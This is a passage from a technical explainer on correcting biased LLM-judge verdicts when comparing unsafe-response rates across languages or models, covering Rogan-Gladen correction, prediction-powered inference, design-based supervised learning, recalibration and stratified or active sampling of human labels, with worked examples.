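where each difference is the borrowing group's value minus the lending group's. If B borrows the English error rates in the hidden case, this is (0.2 × −0.40 − 0.8 × 0.01)/0.88, or −10 points. B comes out at 10%, the same as English. Dividing by J undoes the shrinking of the gap, but it also magnifies whatever distortion the unequal errors have caused.

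In Fiedler's simulations, a judge graded two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates produced more bias than not correcting, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Even a difference in J of 0.05 made the intervals too narrow at moderate values of J.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

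Fiedler then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning and chose an answer. Two judges saw the reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for validation and the rest for testing.

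For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the error rates on Qwen's responses and applied them to both models, as a company might do when comparing a new model with one it has already checked. The separate correction used error rates estimated on each model's own responses. The gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Difference in J | Raw gap | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
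|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
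| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges' raw verdicts put it well behind. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by the judge's J for Qwen, 0.38, widened it to −33, with an interval wrongly placed entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

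Part of the judges' apparent error may arise because they assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the reference label depended only on the final letter. If a model chose the correct letter but gave insufficient reasoning, a judge that rightly rejected the answer would have lower measured sensitivity. This may help explain the very low J in biology. It is a weaker explanation in mathematics, where Gemma 4 31B had a J of about 0.65 for both models and the shared correction still made a virtual tie look like a clear lead for Qwen.

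Fiedler compares models, but the result also holds for languages and topics because the formulas apply to any two sets of responses. The size of the error will vary, but there is little reason to expect it to be smaller between languages, since some graders' verdicts change considerably when only the language changes.

### J and its difference as checks

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before relying on any corrected comparison. Fiedler treats a low J as a warning that the corrected rates will be unstable, and a difference that is clearly not zero as a warning that the models should not share error rates. Fiedler adds that an interval for the difference that contains zero is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, both intervals contain zero, yet both shared corrections are wrong.

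The check can also miss differences that matter, because a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity offset each other in J but push the corrected rate in the same direction in the formula for the borrowing error. On the engineering questions, for example, Mistral Large had a higher sensitivity for Gemma than for Qwen (0.71 against 0.65) and a lower specificity (0.64 against 0.80). Both differences favored Gemma, but they partly cancelled in J, so the interval for the difference in J contained zero even though the interval for the difference in specificity did not. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer.

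Each of these checks requires human labels in every group, so sharing error rates then saves much less labeling. A researcher with enough labels to show that the error rates match usually has enough to correct each group separately.

### Correcting with predictive values

Sensitivity and specificity start from the true label. One can also start from the verdict and ask how often it is right. For flagged responses, the answer is the grader's precision, also called its positive predictive value. With the share of unflagged responses that are truly positive, the true rate is

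share positive among flagged × apparent rate + share positive among unflagged × (1 − apparent rate)

In language B of the hidden case, 100 of every 108 flagged responses are unsafe, as are 100 of every 892 unflagged ones. The formula gives 0.926 × 0.108 + 0.112 × 0.892, or 20%. The formula doesn't divide by J, so its estimate is much more precise. With the same 2,000 graded and 200 labelled responses per language, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, compared with 4.1 for the Rogan-Gladen correction and 3.5 for the human labels alone.

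Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, cite a proof that this method always has the smaller mean squared error when the validation sample is a random sample of the population in question. They studied what happens when the population later changes. For example, a statistical office might label some aerial photographs once, train a program to count the houses with solar panels, and run it for months while people install more panels. Predictive values change with the true rate, so those estimated from the original photographs gradually become less accurate.

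Suppose the developers improve the model, and its unsafe rate in B falls from 20% to 10% while the grader's error rates stay the same. The apparent rate falls to 5.9%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 10%, but the old predictive values give 16%, which hides more than half of the improvement. Meertens and colleagues prove that if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 or lower, estimates based on the old predictive values leave out at least 36% of any change in the true rate, and a larger validation sample does not reduce this error.

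For the same reason, one group's predictive values cannot be used to correct another group's rate, even if the grader has the same error rates for both. In the equal-errors case, applying the English predictive values to B gives a rate of 17.2% instead of 20%. The corrected gap is 7.2 points, which is further from the true gap of 10 points than the raw gap of 8.8.

Predictive values are thus better when researchers have a fresh random validation sample from each group. If a group's labels come from an earlier version of the model with a different true rate, sensitivity and specificity are safer, provided that the grader's error rates in that group have not changed. Fiedler's results are a reason to check that they haven't with some new labels, since a new version of a model may write answers that the grader judges more or less accurately.

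## Correcting with the grader's measured mistakes

Researchers can also correct a group's rate without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. They measure the mean error of the grader's labels in that group and subtract it from the apparent rate. This method needs a random validation sample from every group, and with such samples it estimates the gap between groups more precisely than the Rogan-Gladen correction does.

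### Subtracting the mean error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed the method (PPI for short) for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. For a rate, it has three steps. Researchers first average the grader's labels in the group, counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0, which gives the apparent rate. They then take a random validation sample from the same group, subtract each reference label from the grader's label, and average the differences. Finally, they subtract this mean error from the apparent rate:

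corrected rate = apparent rate − average of (grader's label − reference label)

Each difference is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct verdict, so their mean estimates the group's signed bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

In the hidden case, the apparent rate is 10.8% in both English and language B. The grader's mean error is +0.8 percentage points in English and −9.2 in B. For every 1,000 responses in B, it raises 8 false alarms and misses 100 unsafe responses. Subtracting each language's mean error from its apparent rate gives the true rates, 10% in English and 20% in B.

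Researchers have to measure the mean error separately for each group. If they pooled equal numbers of labels from the two languages, they would find a mean error of −4.2 points and correct both rates to 15%. A pooled correction subtracts the same number from both rates, so it leaves the apparent gap between them unchanged.

PPI makes no assumption about why the grader errs, and it works even if J is zero. But the grader must be fixed before anyone measures its error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions do not depend on the data used to correct them. If researchers reword the grader's prompt after reading its mistakes on the validation sample, the grader will probably make fewer mistakes on that sample than on other responses, and the correction will be too small.

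### Precision, and a weight for the grader

The corrected rate has two sources of random error, the graded responses and the labelled ones:

variance = a(1 − a)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here a is the apparent rate among n graded responses, d is the rate at which the grader disagrees with the reference labels, b is its signed bias, and m is the number of labelled responses. When n is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which is small if the grader rarely disagrees with people.

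A poor grader can make prediction-powered inference (PPI) less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose that 1% of responses are unsafe and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. It then raises about two false alarms for every unsafe response. With 2,000 graded and 200 labelled responses, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for PPI and 0.7 for the human labels alone.

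Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (apparent rate − grader's rate in the validation sample)

The human rate is the share of positives among the reference labels. The term in brackets shows whether the validation sample happened to contain unusually many or few responses that the grader flags. If λ is 1, the formula is ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0, it ignores the grader. The most precise choice is

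λ = covariance of the two labels / [(1 + m/n) × variance of the grader's labels]

which researchers estimate from the data. The weight falls towards zero as the grader's labels become less informative. In the example with 1% unsafe responses it is 0.28, and the standard error drops to 0.6 points, slightly below that of the human labels. In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled cases, the tuned version behaved like ordinary PPI when the predictions were accurate and like the human labels when they were poor, and it was essentially never worse than either.

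For the hidden case, with 2,000 graded and 200 labelled responses per language, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Method | English | Language B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| PPI | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| PPI++ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The 95% interval around the ten-point gap runs from about 5 to 15 points with PPI, and from 3 to 17 with human labels alone.

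The gain can also be expressed as a number of human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, and N is the total number of responses, labelled or not. In English ρ² is 0.72, so the 200 labels are worth about 580. In B it is 0.40, and they are worth about 310. The grader therefore saves the least labelling in the language where it is worst. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2. Because correlation falls when the behaviour is rare, ρ² is only 0.27 in the example with 1% unsafe responses, although the grader has the same error rates there as in English.

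### Why the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse

In the hidden case, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. One reason is that it divides by J, which is only 0.49 in B. Another is that it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. If 40 of 200 randomly chosen responses are unsafe, that alone suggests a true rate near 20%, but the correction doesn't use this evidence. Leaving it out helps only when the validation sample has a different true rate from the responses being corrected.

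*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the ordering in the table holds generally. If J is positive and both samples are large, PPI's variance is never higher than that of the Rogan-Gladen correction, and they are equal only for a perfect grader. With yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Correcting with predictive values from a random validation sample also reaches it, which is why that method had the same standard error of 2.6 points.

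The paper's simulations used 2,000 responses, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and graders with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The Rogan-Gladen estimates were noticeably biased when only 20 responses had labels.

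These comparisons omit the estimate from human labels alone, which would have been a strong baseline. By the variance formulas, most of the simulated graders with equal error rates were so weak that ordinary PPI was less precise than that estimate. Much of the advantage of PPI++ in those cases comes from giving the grader little weight.

The same is true of the paper's test on Chatbot Arena votes, where the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. PPI++ reduced them to 27 to 30 points, and its 90% intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each validation sample would alone give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges in this test added nothing useful.

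### Tests with few labels

Better graders help, even with small samples. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated the share of a shopping search engine's top four results that were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give on their own. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. Judging 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as judging 60,000, because by then the 30 labelled queries accounted for almost all the uncertainty.

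Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a software package that applies PPI to common statistical tests. In its example, the correction changes the conclusion. A student is building a tool for practising job interviews and wants to know whether a new "plain writing" prompt improves its written feedback. The judge scores feedback on 60 practice sessions under each prompt, out of 25 points. The new prompt scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to +0.98, so it appears to have no effect.

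The student then scores 15 random sessions under both prompts, without seeing which prompt produced which text. The judge's scores agree closely with the student's (intraclass correlation 0.83). Yet the corrected difference is +1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge had been giving longer texts higher scores, which put plain writing at a disadvantage because it is shorter.

Arawjo constructed this case from a real rubric and synthetic scores, and set the judge's preference for length so that it would nearly cancel a true improvement of 1.5 points. The example shows that PPI can remove a bias nobody suspected, but it doesn't show how often biases in real judges hide effects of this size. Over 60 random versions of the data, the corrected estimates averaged +1.46 points, but the verdict changed in only about 63% of them, so the correction was less decisive than a single example suggests.

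A second demonstration used 860 real essays on four topics, written by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays, and their average scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The models overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, their agreement with the raters was "substantial" by the usual standard, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

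After correction with those 120 labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo notes that the correction hardly reduced the estimated differences and mainly showed how uncertain they were. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of labelled essays, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time, as it should be when there is no real difference. These results are better evidence than the constructed case, but they can't show how well PPI detects a real gap between topics, because there wasn't one.

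Like the Rogan-Gladen variance formula, PPI adds no uncertainty for grader error when the grader makes no mistakes on the validation sample, even if that sample is small. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false alarm and one invented miss to each group's labels, which keeps the estimated error at zero but adds some uncertainty. The package does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 labels per group, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Rare behaviour needs many more. If 1% of responses are unsafe and the grader misses half of them, more than a third of random samples of 200 responses will contain no misses.

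### Regressions with a group term

Two groups of responses may differ in more than language. If the prompts in B include more questions about weapons, researchers can use a regression to compare the languages with the topic held constant. Unequal grader errors distort regressions too. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, cite a 2025 result by Ludwig and colleagues that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a regression by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. But at that accuracy, errors can distort a simple gap between two equally large groups by at most ten percentage points.

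Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a correction for this purpose, called *design-based supervised learning* (DSL). Researchers choose a random subset of the responses for human labelling and record each response's *inclusion probability*, the known chance of being chosen. They then train a model that predicts the human label from the grader's label, the group and anything else that may help. Every response receives an adjusted label:

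adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / inclusion probability

For responses without a human label, the adjusted label is the prediction. The researchers then run their regression on the adjusted labels, with group as an explanatory variable.

Suppose each language has 2,000 responses, and 200 of them are chosen at random for labelling, so that the inclusion probability is 0.1. For simplicity, let the prediction be the grader's own verdict. A missed unsafe response in the labelled subset then gets an adjusted label of 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1, or 10, because it represents ten such misses in the full set. A false alarm gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9. These values are right on average, though meaningless for a single response. In B the grader flags 216 responses, and the labelled subset contains on average 20 misses and 1.6 false alarms. The adjusted labels add up on average to 216 +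 200 − 16 = 400, or 20% of the 2,000 responses. In English they add up on average to 216 + 20 − 36 = 200, or 10%. A linear regression with language as its only variable gives B a coefficient of ten points, the difference between the two rates.

The guarantee comes from knowing each response's probability of being chosen for labelling. Dividing each labelled response's error by that probability makes the errors in the labelled subset represent those in all the responses, so the grader's predictions cancel out on average. In large samples, the coefficients are therefore correct on average and their confidence intervals are valid, however biased the grader is, even if its bias differs between groups. The probabilities may vary between responses, but none may be zero. For example, if researchers never labelled responses the grader had passed, they could not correct for the faults it missed.

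To prevent overfitting, DSL splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the human labels in the other parts. This is safer than the common practice of training a model on the human labels and analysing its predictions as if they were true labels. That practice works only if the model has learned the right relationship.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. One regression related the topic of 10,000 bills in the US Congress to three traits of their sponsors, with GPT-3 as the grader. Only DSL and the use of human labels alone gave estimates with little bias and reliable confidence intervals. DSL's total error was 14% lower than that of human labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

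In the other 17 datasets, they estimated simple rates from 100 human labels. For misinformation, where the grader was 78% accurate, the rate from its uncorrected labels was off by 9.0 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true rate 96% of the time. Its total error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the grader was 57% accurate, DSL removed a bias of 35 points, but its total error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the grader contributed almost nothing.

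DSL and PPI are closely related, and they give nearly the same estimate for a simple rate with equal inclusion probabilities. It is less clear which works better in practice. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods using different numbers of expert labels and found a trade-off between bias and variance. Arawjo chose PPI partly because earlier work had found DSL's performance inconsistent.

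### Very small groups

Some groups have too few labels for a useful correction. If B had only 30 human labels instead of 200, the standard error of its PPI estimate would be 5.8 points. One could borrow strength from other languages by *partial pooling*, which replaces the group's own mean error with a compromise:

estimated error = w × group's own mean error + (1 − w) × average error across groups

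w = t² / (t² + v)

Here t is the standard deviation of the true errors across groups, and v is the variance of the group's mean error. A group with few labels has a large v, so its estimate moves further towards the average.

Suppose the grader's errors in a large set of languages average −1 point with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each language has 30 labels that are about as informative as B's. Then w is about 0.33, and partial pooling reduces the typical error of a corrected rate from 5.8 points to 3.4. But B's true error is unusually large, at −9.2 points, and partial pooling estimates it as only about −3.7 on average. B's corrected rate is therefore about 14.5% instead of 20%. If English has enough labels of its own, the gap between B and English is 4.5 points instead of 10.

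Partial pooling makes the rates more accurate for most groups but less accurate for those where the grader is unusually bad, which are the groups that prompted the correction. The bias is smaller if researchers pool only languages in which they expect similar errors, such as those with the same script and similar amounts of training text. They also need enough groups to estimate t. With three or four languages, the estimate is mostly guesswork, and a value that is too small amounts to using one pooled correction.

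Some ways of borrowing information from other groups don't bias the estimated gap. PPI++ is unbiased for any weight λ chosen independently of the labels used in the correction, so a small group can use a weight estimated from other groups. DSL can likewise train its prediction model on labels from every language. As long as the correction uses the group's own labels, a poor weight or model only makes the result less precise. But this borrowing can't make up for having almost no labels. In B, even the best weight would reduce the standard error only from 5.8 to 5.7 points.

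### Recalibrating the grader

Another approach is to correct the verdicts themselves. A grader that outputs a confidence score is *calibrated* if its scores match how often cases are truly positive. For example, about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% should be positive. A grader can be calibrated overall but overconfident in one group and underconfident in another. *Multicalibration* requires it to be calibrated within every group, at every level of confidence.

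*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that choose between two answers. Its method, CaLLM, takes the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and uses human preferences to learn where that confidence is systematically wrong. The paper defined groups by the order of the answers, their relative length and whether they came from the judge's own model family. It did not test groups defined by language.

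Across five datasets, CaLLM reduced the worst calibration error by a median of 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. It also raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It did better than methods that used the same kind of labelled data but applied one correction to all groups. Adding each comparison's group as an explicit input reduced the errors further, and for length it nearly halved them on the three largest datasets. This suggests that researchers who recalibrate a grader for a comparison between languages should include the language as an input.

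Recalibration still needs a labelled sample to learn from. The datasets contained between 709 and about 74,000 human-labelled comparisons, and most of the largest gains came on the larger datasets. According to the paper, the method's guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and it may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

Even a perfectly calibrated grader can give a wrong gap if researchers turn its confidence into yes/no verdicts. Suppose it gives every English response a 10% chance of being unsafe and every response in B a 20% chance. If those are the true rates, it is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and averaging its confidence gives the right gap. But with a 50% cut-off, it flags nothing in either language, so the measured gap is zero.

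Researchers also need labels to check whether the recalibration worked. They can't simply reuse the labels they used to fit it, because a recalibrated grader will have a mean error near zero on those even if it is still biased on new responses. They can set some labels aside, or use *cross-prediction*, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed for this problem in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Like DSL, cross-prediction trains on some of the labels and measures the error on the rest, then rotates the parts so that every label serves both purposes. Zrnic and Candès found that it had more statistical power than setting some labels aside once, and that its intervals usually varied less.

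A better grader makes the estimated gap more precise with the same number of human labels. If recalibration raised the grader's sensitivity and specificity in B to their English levels, the standard error of the gap estimated with PPI++ would fall from 2.6 points to 2.0, with 200 human labels per language in both cases.

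## Choosing which responses people label

The corrections described so far mostly used a simple random sample of human labels from each group. Other ways of sampling can give a more precise estimate of the gap between groups with the same number of labels. As with design-based supervised learning, every response must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling, called its inclusion probability.

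### Known, nonzero probabilities

A team with few reviewers may ask them to check only the responses that the grader flagged. In the hidden case, the model is truly ten points less safe in language B than in English, but the grader reports no gap. Out of 1,000 responses in B, the grader flags 108, and the reviewers confirm that 100 are unsafe. They don't check the other 892, so the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10%, if all of those are unsafe, to 100%, if none are. It is actually 50%, but the team can't learn this by labeling more flagged responses. Out of 1,000 English responses, the grader also flags 108, and the reviewers confirm 90. The team would then report unsafe rates of 10% in B and 9% in English, a gap of one point instead of ten.

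If every response has some chance of selection, researchers can sample unevenly and correct for it by weighting each labelled response by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, credits this method to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). Suppose B has 2,000 responses, of which the grader flags 216. People label half of the flagged responses and find 100 unsafe, then label a twentieth of the rest and find 10 unsafe. Weighting gives the correct total of 100 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 400 unsafe responses, or 20% of the 2,000. Without weights, the unsafe rate would appear to be 56%, and the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 91% instead of 50%.

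Kim points out that researchers often compare a grader with experts on a convenience sample. Each response's chance of being included in such a sample is unknown, so weighting can't correct the sample. Researchers can learn how a grader fails by auditing hard cases, as in Crayton's study of pressure prompts, but they need weights to estimate how often it fails.

The simplest valid design is to label a random sample of fixed size from each group. Sampling at random from all responses together is also valid, but it leaves small groups with few labels. In one test from *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, only about 9 of 200 randomly placed labels came from people aged 50 or over.

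### More labels where the errors vary

*Stratified sampling* divides the responses into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. For comparing languages, a natural choice is one stratum for each combination of language and grader verdict. Researchers average the human labels in each stratum and weight each average by the stratum's share of its language's responses. A language with 200 responses therefore counts as much towards the gap as one with 20,000.

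The number of labels in each stratum can follow *Neyman allocation*, which *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces to 1934:

labels in a stratum ∝ weight of the stratum × standard deviation within it

If the researchers also use the grader's verdicts to correct their estimate, the standard deviation that matters is that of the grader's errors. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive a rule that takes more labels from strata where these errors vary more. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch and Maynez (2024) likewise expect stratification to help when the grader's performance varies across the data.

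In the hidden case, the standard deviation of the grader's errors is 0.17 in English and 0.32 in B. With 400 labels, Neyman allocation assigns 139 to English and 261 to B. The table compares this split with other designs, assuming 2,000 graded responses per language. The first two rows use prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The last two use weighted averages of the human labels.

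| Design | English: flagged / not flagged | Language B: flagged / not flagged | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random samples | 22 / 178 | 22 / 178 | 2.7 |
| Neyman allocation between languages | 15 / 124 | 28 / 233 | 2.6 |
| Equal numbers in all four strata | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3.1 |
| Neyman allocation across all four strata | 36 / 85 | 25 / 254 | 2.4 |

Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses gives the least precise estimate of the gap. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses in B, where the grader's misses are, and this design puts only a quarter of the labels there.

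Neyman allocation between languages gains little, since an equal split would need only about 38 more labels to match it. Kim finds similarly modest savings of at most 12.9% of the labels when the grader predicts human ratings very well in one stratum and badly in the other, and about 2% when the difference is moderate. The calculation also assumes that the researchers already know the grader's errors. If they wrongly expected more errors in English and swapped the two numbers, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and they would lose more than the right allocation gains.

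The potential gain is larger when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. With 200 labels for 2,000 responses, the best plan is to label all of the roughly 58 flagged responses and 142 of the others. The standard error of the rate is then about 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for a simple random sample analysed with PPI++. But about 86% of the time, the 142 unflagged responses will include none of the unsafe responses the grader missed. The estimate is then about 0.9%, and the labels give no sign that the grader missed any. If the 142 include one missed response, it represents nearly 14 unflagged responses and raises the estimate to about 1.6%.

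### Stratification in practice

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such designs in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using four existing datasets for which all the human labels were known. Three recorded which of two answers people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, covered 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions and recorded whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They hid the labels, revealed only those that each design selected, and measured the mean squared error of the resulting estimate.

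They divided the responses into ten strata by the grader's score and sampled each in proportion to its size. Without these strata, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data. With them, even the best possible linear correction of the estimate using the grader's scores reduced the error by only a further 1% to 5%, because both methods draw on the same information.

Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu and colleagues collected more human labels in strata where the grader's confidence suggested those labels would vary. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader scored the answers in the top stratum close to 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, even though people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the grader's probabilities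 more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests. If a grader were confidently wrong in one language, the rule would similarly assign fewer labels to that language.

### The same prompts in every group

If the groups are translations of one set of prompts, people can label the responses to the same prompts in every language. Arawjo requires this for paired comparisons, which can use a prompt's labels only if people have labelled its responses under every condition. The correction then uses the difference between the grader's errors on the two responses to each prompt, and the variance of this difference is

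variance of errors in English + variance of errors in B − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the grader tends to make the same mistake on both responses. In the hidden case, with 200 prompts labelled in both languages, a correlation of 0.2 between the errors reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.7 points to 2.5. The correlation can't exceed about 0.36, because the grader misses ten times as many unsafe responses in B as in English, so most of its misses in B have no matching miss in English. Even a correlation of 0.36 would only reduce the standard error to 2.3 points. Pairing therefore tends to help less when the errors are very unequal, and it also requires the same number of labels in each language.

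Researchers should choose a sampling design suited to the gap they want to report, since more precise rates don't guarantee a better comparison. In Liu and colleagues' tests, allocating labels by the grader's confidence made most of the 19 individual rates more accurate, but it identified the best system less often than proportional sampling did (97.2% of trials versus 99.1%).

### Learning from a pilot

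Neyman allocation requires variances that nobody knows before collecting labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) therefore estimates them as the labels arrive. A simpler two-stage design starts with a small random pilot, estimates how much the errors vary in each group, and allocates the remaining labels based on those estimates.

A small pilot can lead to a poor allocation of labels. With 40 pilot labels per language in the hidden case, the English pilot contains no grader errors about a third of the time. Applying the formula literally would then assign all the remaining labels to B. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum number of labels for each group, or by choosing an allocation halfway between the formula's result and an equal split.

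Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can also introduce bias. If the pilot happens to find few unsafe responses in a stratum, the labels seem to vary little, so the stratum receives few further labels and the pilot's low rate keeps a large weight in the average. If the pilot happens to find many, the stratum receives more labels, and the pilot's high rate gets less weight. On average, the estimated unsafe rate is therefore too low.

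Liu and colleagues found that this caused biases of up to 1.8 points. When they combined the labels in a way that avoids the bias, their pilot-based allocation did not beat proportional sampling for any of the 19 systems. When they simply pooled all the labels, it beat proportional sampling for 14 systems, but an allocation based only on the grader's scores did better than the pilot-based one for all 19. Averaging the two allocations improved on the scores alone for 17 systems. However, the usual 95% intervals then contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time, and the averaged allocation helped in only one of eight tests on the preference data.

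These results give little reason to run a pilot just to improve the allocation. A pilot is more useful for deciding how many labels the study needs. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can make the grader look better than it is, leading researchers to collect too few labels. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of the grader's quality.

### Active sampling

Researchers can also set a separate inclusion probability for each response. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that the variance is lowest when

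inclusion probability ∝ √(expected squared error of the grader's label)

For yes/no labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the label is wrong. A response with a 36% chance of a wrong label should therefore be six times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance. In practice, these chances have to be estimated from the grader's confidence or by a second model trained to predict the grader's errors.

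An unexpected error on a response that had almost no chance of selection can distort the estimated rate. A response with an inclusion probability of 0.1% has a weight of 1,000, so in a group of 2,000 responses, a single miss of this kind would raise the estimated rate by 50 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the active probabilities with uniform ones. If researchers label 10% of the responses and give both sets of probabilities equal weight, no probability falls below 5%, and a single miss raises the rate by at most one point.

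Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that active sampling can be worse than uniform sampling when the error predictions are inaccurate. In three text-labelling tests, they predicted errors from GPT-4o's stated confidence, which was often too high, and active sampling frequently gave wide intervals. Their method estimates how far to move from active towards uniform sampling, allowing for mistakes in the error predictions. It was essentially never worse than active or uniform sampling.

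Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though. In Liu and colleagues' tests on AttributedQA, an adaptation of the robust method beat a uniform version of the same procedure for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score strata for only four.

### A test of targeted sampling

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* proposes *perspective-driven inference* (PDI), which applies active sampling to groups of people who may judge the same text differently. A language model first predicts everyone's ratings. The researchers collect some human ratings at random and train a second model to predict the size of the language model's errors from each person's age, gender and other traits. They collect the remaining ratings in batches, favouring people for whom they expect large errors, and update the predictions after each batch. They then use inverse-probability weights and PPI++ to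 produce an estimate for each group.

The main tests used 1,000 ratings each of politeness and offensiveness, with GPT-5.2 as the language model and a budget of 200 human ratings. Each error below is the average distance from the full-data rate over 20 trials, in percentage points.

| Task and age group | Human ratings, uniform | Human ratings, PDI | Error, uniform | Error, PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
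| Politeness, 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of three age groups | – | – | 6.4 | 7.1 |
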